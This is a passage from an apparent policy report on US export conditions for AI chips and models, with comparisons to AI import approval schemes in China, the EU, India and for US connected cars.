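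Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. They cite the IAPS study for these figures, but its summary estimates that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with a chipmaker's profits.

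A well-equipped opponent can manipulate the timing to some extent or take control of a landmark server. Operators can reduce these risks by placing many servers near high-risk countries. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny variations in its hardware instead of by a key, and achieved up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

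A chip also has to be running and connected before it can respond to a landmark server. The check would therefore miss replica servers in a warehouse, like those in the Super Micro case, because nobody expects boxed servers to respond. A deadline for each chip to come online would help, since a diverted chip would miss it or respond from too far away. Somebody would then have to act, because, as *5G CATS* (2026) notes, current systems only report a chip's location and leave enforcement to others.

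### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips. It would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland.

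The act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The act's effect will depend on the rules Commerce writes. The committee's version calls for location verification by whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate". Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring would be weaker if it relied on the operator's own records. The bill does not require chips to shut down if they are in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

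Nvidia belongs to an industry group that used to argue that tracking chips was untested and might be infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which covers more than 100,000 chips so far, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the start of that month, Nvidia had reportedly demanded that Southeast Asian cloud companies use it if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

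The customer installs the software on its own servers, where it collects data on the chips' inventory, temperature, faults and firmware, the basic code built into the hardware. It estimates location from this data and from network delays. But Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and it has not disclosed what will happen to a neocloud that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's technical description says the software can prove a chip's integrity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The Malaysian firm's H200s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence could monitor them but not prove their integrity. The new requirement would apparently not cover the hospital group if it ran its own servers.

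### Who the customer is

Counting chips does not establish who is using them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November that the company had studied all the sites where the Singapore firm Megaspeed used Nvidia chips and had "counted every one." The United States and Singapore have nevertheless been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

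Exporters already run basic KYC checks, in which they mostly collect a company's name, address, declared affiliations and accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter checks for high-risk sales, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. The seller would trace ownership to the people who ultimately control the buyer, identify its directors and major shareholders, and record where the chips will run and what they will do. It would then compare all the names with US sanctions lists and BIS's lists of restricted companies.

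Commercial software can do much of this comparison, including searching corporate filings for hidden links. But the software depends on up-to-date records, which some countries do not keep, and a careful buyer can put several companies between itself and the purchase. The check also happens before export, so if the hospital group passed in January and a defense company bought it in June, nobody would notice without another check.

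The hospital deployment needs at least three of these checks. The server supplier has to check the Malaysian firm, and the US company has to check the hospital group. The Malaysian firm should also know who rents its other servers. The presumption of knowledge in BIS's November rule gives suppliers a stronger reason to insist on this. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips.

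A KYC audit checks whether the exporter made these inquiries. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, exporters would upload a report on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips. A BIS platform would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records and flag any large customer that had no report, since an exporter could try to avoid scrutiny by not disclosing that a customer had reached the threshold. Officials would then read the high-risk files themselves. The audit can catch a careless or dishonest exporter, but a shell company that deceived an honest exporter could also deceive the auditor, since both would be reading the same documents.

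### What the customer does with the computing power

The simplest check on use is to compare a customer's declared use with its known line of business. The hospital group would declare that it uses the system to read scans and draft letters, and an auditor would look for hospitals in its accounts and official registrations. Local expertise helps, because some countries' business records are hard to obtain. The check gets a low rating because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the purchase.

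An audit of computing power measures how much computation the customer used. The data center calculates this by multiplying each chip's maximum speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Suppose the hospital group uses 100 of the H200s for 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Each chip can perform up to 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the total is about 6.2 × 10^23 operations.

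An auditor can compare this with what the declared work should need. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 5,000 tokens per discharge letter therefore needs about 10^15 operations per letter, or 10^21 for a million letters. The hospital group would have used around 600 times as much. Reading scans might explain part of the difference, but the auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest.

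When Avellar and Grunewald proposed these audits, no US rule limited how much computing power a foreign data center could provide to a particular customer. The audits can now be used to check the November data center rule's threshold for restricted companies. But that threshold is in TPP, which measures the computing power available to customers at one time, while the audits add up the operations customers perform over weeks or months. An auditor checking the threshold would therefore look first at how many chips each customer had been assigned.

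The data center's billing records and system logs already contain the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today but notes that one provider's records do not cover a customer's use elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest closing this gap by having cloud companies share warnings about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

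Software can also estimate what kind of work a chip is doing from its power consumption and network traffic. In the research that Ansari reviews, such classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier mislabeled 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs, it would correctly flag 19 training runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also separate training from other computing, which would not help an officer tell whether a model is writing a discharge letter or attack code.

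### Lessons from supercomputer exports

US officials faced a similar problem with supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s. India wanted a Cray to forecast the monsoon, and Washington feared it might also be used for nuclear weapons research or codebreaking. In the late 1980s the United States approved a less powerful model than India had first requested. The approval was for a weather center in New Delhi, under a security plan that restricted who could use the machine. Officials approved other sensitive sales site by site too. By the 1990s the standard safeguards included usage logs that US officials could ask to inspect.

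In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported that visits after shipment could help detect a computer's physical diversion but, as officials usually conducted them, did not verify its use. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right room without learning whether it was used for weather forecasts or weapons calculations. Some governments did not allow the visits at all.

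Finding the chips in an AI data center likewise does not show which model runs on them. Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's identity and firmware, and Nvidia's description of it mentions no check on the model. Suppose the Malaysian firm replaced the approved model with an open-weight one, or kept the model and removed its filters. The serial numbers would still match, the chips would respond to the landmark server as quickly as before, and the invoices would still go to the hospital group. Officials would need evidence about the software, such as attestation of the running model, to notice the change.

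## Setting the conditions and deciding the application

By this stage the officer has test results for the hospital model, an inspection report from the Malaysian data center and records of who owns the hospital group. All of these will have gaps. The officer can refuse the application because of those gaps, or approve it on conditions that reduce the risk. For example, if the hospital group might share its account with someone else, the license can limit the number of users and require the US company to report unusual traffic.

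In the United States, a 1995 executive order lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for ordinary export licenses submitted to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case goes to progressively more senior officials and can reach the president. The government is supposed to finish within 90 days. For AI, it has also tried faster routes, including a list of approved buyers and advance clearance for data center operators.

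### Individual licenses for chips to China

BIS published the conditions for selling H200-class chips to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000, so applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

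The applicant must make nine certifications, three of which mainly protect American buyers. It must report how many of the chips it has sold in the United States, show that exports to China won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers, and show that those exports won't exceed half of US sales. For example, if Nvidia has sold 100,000 H200s for use in the United States, it can send at most 50,000 to China.

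BIS measures this cap in chips in its introduction to the rule, but in total processing performance (TPP) in the binding text. For the H200 alone, both measures give the same limit. If Nvidia sold China a slower version that BIS treated as the same product, the TPP cap would allow more chips. The cap is based on all US sales since the chip's launch, so it never shrinks, but it stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.

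Five more certifications concern who can use the chips. The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that nobody on certain BIS blacklists will have access to them over a network. It also describes the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and lists the intended remote customers located or headquartered in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

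If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify two promises about models. The buyer promises not to pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees, and not to let a prohibited party remotely use "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Both promises are hard to reconcile with how Chinese AI companies work. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. If it trained one on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would give them to everyone, and the certification has no exception for that. A company with a public chatbot trained on the chips would have to keep Chinese military users out, which is difficult when anyone can open an account.

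The last certification is an independent test. Before each shipment, a laboratory headquartered in the United States checks a sample of the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory can charge for the test but can't own a stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The test has to take place in the United States, and only exports from the United States qualify for individual review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This lets the US government collect a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

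Oddly, the rule treats Chinese companies more strictly abroad than at home. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data center in Hangzhou, BIS will consider the application. If its Singapore subsidiary wants the same chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial, although inspectors could visit Singapore much more easily.

### The chips that China would not admit

Nvidia said in February that it had a license to export small amounts of H200s but had not earned anything from it (The Straits Times, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. If ten buyers each bought the maximum, the total would be a million chips, which would fit under the cap only if Nvidia had sold at least two million H200s in the United States.

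Getting the chips into China took longer. In January the Chinese government had reportedly cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). In March, PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* again described imports as approved. Yet in July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

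The reason was that China ran its own licensing system. Its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, at most 5 percent of what Beijing had reportedly cleared in January. Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, apparently to protect the mainland market for domestic chipmakers.

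By November, Hong Kong held about 600,000 H200s awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Hong Kong could not use them, because at eight chips and about 10 kilowatts per server they would need 750 megawatts, and all its data centers together have about 581.

This stockpile is a weak point in the conditions. The applicant describes security at the buyer's site, but the chips in storage have not reached it yet, and Reuters' sources also said small quantities had moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. The incentive to divert chips is clear, since by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier.

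Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to reassure regulators, but Chinese import limits would also explain the halt. Few of the approved chips have had time to run in Chinese data centers, so there is little evidence yet on whether buyers keep to the conditions.

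### The approved list for the UAE

The UAE rule of July 2026 requires much less of its beneficiaries. They are listed in full in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR, which BIS published in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register. UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a license, and BIS explicitly includes the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. This does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors. Eight US companies and their subsidiaries are on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply.

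The 270-day exemption for the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, runs from July 10, when the rule took effect. Under the regulation, it expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. (Some accounts give April 10, apparently by counting from the rule's publication on July 14.) BIS does not explain how the two could become "U.S. companies" and so keep their status.

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary applications, have no stated role. BIS also intends to look favorably on chip applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but gives no reason for singling it out.

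Companies on the list are still subject to the EAR's bans on particular users and uses, such as weapons programs. The company that takes delivery and all the end users must be on the list. If the Malaysian firm in the hospital example opened a data center in Abu Dhabi, its supplier would need a license for the servers, but Microsoft could equip the same building without one. Microsoft could probably even rent the servers to the hospital group, since under BIS's older advice a cloud customer does not count as receiving the chips.

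The supplement contains no limit on the number of chips, no security standard for the buildings and no duty to screen cloud customers. BIS left the list in place when it tightened its other chip rules in November, according to Holland & Knight.

### Pre-cleared data center operators

BIS had earlier tried a scheme with much stricter entry requirements. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed data center operators to apply to BIS for approval in advance. Once BIS had examined an operator's security, customers and supply chain, exporters could send chips to the operator's approved sites without a license for each order. The operator had to accept inspections and report regularly.

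The January 2025 diffusion rule split these operators into two groups, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Universal validated end users, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, needed a single approval to build in most of the world. National validated end users could come from any country not under a US arms embargo, but BIS approved them only for specified locations.

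Companies with either status faced quotas. A US company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home. It could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and its closest allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. With 100,000 identical chips, it could have put 7,000 in Malaysia. An operator with national status could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to a White House fact sheet from January 2025. Most other large buyers in a country like Malaysia would have had to share a single countrywide quota of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H200s.

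The security standards included the US government's requirements for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators were due to meet a baseline from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS had abandoned the diffusion rule by then, and it removed the whole data center scheme in November 2026, so the standards were never properly tested.

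### Assurances from G42

Conditions can also come from an agreement outside the regulations. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which US officials had distrusted because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. The deal came with a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Reuters reported that May that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

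An agreement like this can be far more detailed than a license form, and it can bind a foreign company that US inspectors have trouble reaching. Enforcement is its weak point. Microsoft would have to bring a claim against a company it partly owns and sells to, so it has reasons to settle a breach quietly.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department added security and reporting conditions of its own when it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 runs US chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls intended to keep the chips and their users within US export and security rules. Eight months after the authorization, G42 was on the UAE list and no longer needed a license.

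### Export packages and a draft with tiers

The American AI Exports Program, unlike export licensing, is meant to increase sales. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that cover everything from chips and cloud services to models and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. The Commerce Department chooses priority packages after consulting other departments, and the winners get preferential access to government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

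The hospital deployment could fit into such a package because health care is one of the uses mentioned in the order. But the companies still have to comply with export controls, so a priority package does not replace a license for the Malaysian servers. Applicants are asked to describe the security measures for their models, but the order doesn't set a test that a model has to pass.

BIS meanwhile sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in late February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In March, Reuters reported on a draft that tied the terms to the size of the order. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees. The draft never took effect, and the rule BIS issued in November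 has no such tiers.

### How few conditions concern the model

These terms are easier to compare when grouped by purpose. Safety conditions govern what the AI system does, such as which requests it refuses. Security conditions keep the chips, weights and accounts away from people who shouldn't have them. Commercial conditions cover money and supply, and diplomatic conditions cover relations between governments.

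| Arrangement | Safety | Security | Commercial | Diplomatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for H200s to China | None | User and use bans, KYC, remote customer list, site security, laboratory test | American orders first, cap at half of US sales, 25% tariff | None in the rule |
| UAE list | None | Named recipients, general user and use bans | G42 and Core42 expected to become US companies | Close military and economic ties |
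| Validated end users | None | Security baseline, customer checks, inspections | Minimum share of computing power in the United States | Quotas by country |
| G42 assurances | General promises on responsible AI | Controls on access to US technology | Tied to Microsoft's investment | Consultation with both governments |
| American AI Exports Program | No set test | Security measures described by the applicant, export controls | Full package of US technology | Target countries |

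The conditions barely address safety. Of the nine certifications for China, six are about security and three are commercial. Even the two about models only restrict who may have them. ByteDance could use licensed H200s to train a model that gives any member of the public instructions for making a nerve agent. This would not break any of the nine certifications as long as no prohibited party used the model and ByteDance kept the weights to itself.

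This follows largely from the decision to license chips, since a BIS officer who approves a shipment of H200s in January can't know what the buyer will train on them in June. But BIS already asks buyers to make promises about the weights they will produce, so it could also ask them to test those models for dangerous abilities and share the results. The closest the US government has come to such a condition is Anthropic's commitment in June to find and fix security risks in Mythos and Fable, which came with a dispute about a model.

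### Rewards for security, or for investment

Supporters of conditional exports argue that the conditions block bad deals and also improve security abroad, because foreign companies will pay for guards, audits and customer checks that their own country's laws don't require if this gets them better access to chips. The 2025 scheme for data centers made that reward very large. An operator with national status could have bought more than six times as many chips as all the buyers without that status in a typical country combined.

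The argument works only if security changes the decision. Suppose better security would cost the Malaysian firm $20 million, and a license is worth $200 million to it. If the improvements raise its chance of approval from 30 to 50 percent, the expected gain is $40 million, and they are worth buying. If officials care mostly about something else and the improvements add only 5 percentage points, the expected gain is $10 million, and the firm would do better to spend its money on what they do care about.

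G42 is the best evidence that access and security can improve together. It moved away from Chinese suppliers, accepted Microsoft's terms and built a controlled environment, and it received first a conditional license and then an exemption. BIS also praises the UAE's own export controls and keeps an enforcement officer in the country.

Investment also played a part in the UAE rule. In its reasons for the rule, BIS cites Emirati investment in the United States of more than $1 trillion, including in AI, alongside the UAE's export controls and its help against Iran. We can't tell from this how much each factor counted. The favorable treatment promised to MGX is hard to explain as a reward for security, since BIS mentions nothing that MGX has done to protect chips. The March draft would have gone further and made investment one way for a country to qualify for the largest orders.

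The China rule fits the incentive argument even less well. President Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Nvidia lobbied for months before the January rule. The approved buyers could reportedly each buy up to 100,000 chips, so a company with excellent security seems to have gained nothing over one that barely met the conditions. Each allowance also provided about 130 times as much computing power as a foreign data center can now provide to such companies before its chip supplier needs a license.

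A reasonable argument for asking for investment is that a country with large assets in the United States has more to lose if it lets chips leak to China. But those assets also make officials reluctant to act, because a dispute over missing chips might lead to the loss of American jobs and data centers. Applicants such as a hospital group in Manila also have no such investment to offer, even if their security is good.

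Threats can create incentives too. In its November rule, BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. This gives Malaysia a reason to police its data centers even if they never receive better terms. The reason would be stronger if BIS had stated how much evasion a country may tolerate before facing these measures.

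On balance, the incentive argument is sound for a published standard that any buyer can meet, but weak for the current arrangements. US law keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders can't check whether secure applicants do better than rich ones. BIS could settle much of the doubt by publishing the security level and outcome of each application, without company names.

### Conditions for the hospital deployment

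A license for the hospital deployment could include the conditions below. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that the hospital group uses 100 H200s in 13 servers.

| Condition | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The US company supplies only the tested version, with its filters on | Safety | Monthly attestation of the running software |
| A doctor signs every scan reading and discharge letter before anyone relies on it | Safety | Random sample of 300 records each quarter |
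| The US company reports any successful jailbreak within 72 hours | Safety | Incident reports compared with account logs |
| The weights stay encrypted on the 13 named servers | Security | Log of every use of the decryption key |
| Only hospital staff have accounts, up to a maximum of 2,000 | Security | Account list compared with the payroll |

Each condition is specific enough that an inspector can tell whether somebody has broken it, unlike a promise to address risks "proactively". The evidence also has to be in proportion to the danger. As in safeguards testing, a sample of 300 records without a failure supports the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. That seems enough for discharge letters, but a single unexplained use of the decryption key would justify an investigation, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights.

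The officer should also leave some conditions out of the license. A duty to buy American servers would not help patients, and a ban on all changes to the software would stop the US company from repairing a faulty filter. If there are too many conditions, the hospital group might instead download an open-weight model, which comes with no such license and no monitoring by its developer.

U.S. officials would probably insist on the conditions about model weights and accounts. They have much less reason to require a doctor's signature, since a misread scan in Manila harms nobody in the United States. If Philippine officials want that condition, they will have to impose it themselves.

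## How importing countries approve foreign AI systems

Officials in Manila would need their own approval procedure before they could require a doctor's signature on every discharge letter. Few countries have one designed for AI, but each scheme below has parts that an importing country could copy or should avoid.

| Scheme | Who applies | What officials examine | What they approve | For how long |
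|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public generative AI in China | The company offering the service | Training data, the model's answers, a security assessment | One service | No fixed term |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The provider, which often assesses itself | Technical file, risk and quality controls | One system for a stated purpose | Four or five years at most, where an outside body issues a certificate |
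| Under-tested models in India (March 2024) | Online platforms | Never specified | Release to Indian users | Never specified |
| Connected cars in the United States | The importer or carmaker | Ownership, origin of the software, security controls | Named transactions | Normally at least one model year |
| Driverless taxis in the Gulf and Europe | The operator | The vehicle, the area, remote supervision, results of earlier trials | A service in a stated area | Varies with the permit |

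An approval scheme that covered only foreign sellers would miss foreign models inside local products. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, switched to a base model made by Alibaba, and US models underlie more than a third of the national AI projects that build on open models, according to the National Law Review. Officials therefore have to check which model a product is built on, regardless of who sells it.

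### China's register of AI services

Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This requirement covers most public chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" in which the company registers its algorithm with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and files the service with the CAC's provincial office. A 2023 rule on synthetic content requires both the service provider and its technical supplier to register their algorithms (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

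Technical guidance from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider checks a sample of its training data for illegal content. It also asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. On a separate set of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95 percent. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions. A national standard replaced the guidance in November 2025.

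The guidance lists political content as the first risk, so officials in Manila can learn little from a Chinese filing about the risk of misread scans or stolen model weights. They could still use fixed pass marks with their own questions.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that China had 748 filed generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* puts the total at 796 on February 28, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 72 in March and April, bringing the total to 868. Filings in those two months averaged 36 a month, about the same pace as in 2025. The lists don't include refusals, so outsiders can't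 tell how hard it is to pass.

A company that builds an application on a filed model, by calling it through an API, registers with a local office instead. Companies had registered about 530 applications this way by the end of April. Under the 2024 guidance, providers were to build only on filed models, so an app that sends its questions to a model in California can't use this easier route.

Foreign companies have mostly adapted by using Chinese models. Samsung turned to Baidu for AI features on its phones in China, and Apple chose Alibaba as a partner. The Cyberspace Administration of China is only partly responsible for the absence of American chatbots, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

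The rules exempt organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the US company sold its letter-drafting tool to a hospital in Shanghai for use by doctors only, it might not have to file, though rules on medical devices and patient data would still apply. The exemption would not cover a chatbot for the hospital's patients. Live services must also display the model's name and their filing or registration number, which costs almost nothing and lets any user check whether a product is on the register.

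### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies much less on officials. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the act applies to providers, importers and distributors worldwide if they place AI on the EU market. The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring or credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, and doesn't need an official's approval before the sale.

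An outside body, known as a notified body, assesses certain biometric systems and many products that already need independent examination under EU safety law. If the US company sold its scan reader to a hospital in Lisbon, the reader would probably fall into the second group as a medical device. The notified body would examine the technical file and the company's quality system, and its certificate could last up to five years. A tool that only drafted letters might not count as high-risk.

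Because the US company is outside the EU, it would also need to appoint an authorized representative there in writing. The representative checks that the declaration and technical file exist, keeps them available for ten years and gives them to the authorities on request, along with any logs it can obtain. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative has to end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. The importer must separately check the paperwork before it sells anything. European officials therefore always have someone under the jurisdiction of their own courts. But a representative with a complete file and no engineers may be unable to explain why the model missed a tumor.

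Most of this is not yet compulsory. An amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. The dates are now as follows, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*:

- On December 2, 2026, new prohibitions took effect, and generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video already on the market before August 2 had to start complying with transparency rules.
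- On December 2, 2027, the duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- On August 2, 2028, they begin for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the changes as a general pause. The scan reader, for example, would still need approval under medical device law in the meantime.

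Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU also need a representative there, unless the model is open source and below the top risk class. That class includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models in this class must also test for serious dangers, report incidents and secure the weights.

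The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules, and the 2026 amendments expanded its role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or the source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU doesn't approve these models before release, so it depends on penalties afterward to make a foreign developer cooperate.

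### India's two-week permission rule

India tried to require approval before release through an advisory that its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued on March 1, 2024. The advisory told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an under-tested or unreliable AI model, to label such models as fallible, and to report back within 15 days. An answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had recently angered officials.

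The advisory did not specify a test, an application form or a deadline for a decision. It also did not define "unreliable". Since every language model makes mistakes, a cautious lawyer would have read the term as covering all of them. Many were already in use in India, so companies had to either switch them off or keep running them without permission.

Start-up founders and investors protested. Within days the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the advisory made no such distinction. Lawyers doubted the ministry could create a licensing system by advisory, because the internet rules it cited gave it no power to license AI models. On March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labeling requirement.

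India's retreat shows how little a permission requirement achieves without a definition of who must apply and someone to read the applications. India never examined a model, so approval before release may still be workable. The Philippines could avoid India's problems by starting with one type of buyer, such as hospitals, and publishing the test first.

### US authorization of connected cars

The United States' most detailed import approval scheme for software covers cars. The government fears that China or Russia could use a car's connections to collect data on Americans or take control of the vehicle. BIS runs this scheme as well as the export controls. The eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the official online code of regulations, prohibits the import or sale of cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The software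 ban begins with model year 2027, and a hardware ban begins with model year 2030.

A carmaker or importer can ask for a specific authorization to make a sale that the rule would otherwise prohibit. The applicant identifies the parties and their ultimate owners, describes the software and what it does, and explains its security standards. It must also assess how well it can keep the Chinese or Russian government from influencing the product. BIS then weighs risks such as data theft and remote control, and it can require outside assessments or a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their suppliers. A decision is due within 90 days, but BIS can extend the deadline. The authorization covers only the named parties and transactions, and BIS can change or withdraw it at any time.

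Companies that think they don't need an authorization usually still have to file a declaration, with supporting evidence, that their software has no prohibited origin. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs an authorization, as CustomsMobile's *“Is-informed” notices* shows. Such a notice is the import equivalent of the letter Anthropic received in June 2026. Unlike the car rule, which doesn't count software as Chinese merely because Chinese citizens worked on it, the letter barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from its models.

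The US decisions on Volvo Cars and Polestar show how much depends on discretion. China's Geely is the majority owner of both companies. In May 2026, Volvo Cars announced that it had received an authorization after discussions with US officials about its governance, technology and data security (Volvo Cars, 2026). A month later, the Commerce Department refused Polestar an authorization, even though Volvo's plant in South Carolina builds the Polestar 3 (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*).

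Local assembly could not have been enough to satisfy the rule, which prohibits a carmaker under Chinese control from selling connected cars even if all the software is American. Volvo faced the same prohibition, so ownership alone doesn't explain why its result differed from Polestar's. BIS does not publish its decisions, and in December Engadget's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* still found no clear explanation. One Polestar dealer has alleged in a lawsuit that the company used the rule as an excuse for an exit it had already planned.

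Secrecy protects trade secrets, and officials may have had intelligence about one company that they couldn't publish. But secrecy also keeps the next applicant from learning what Volvo did right. A refused company can appeal within 45 days and is entitled to written reasons for the appeal decision, but the public never sees them.

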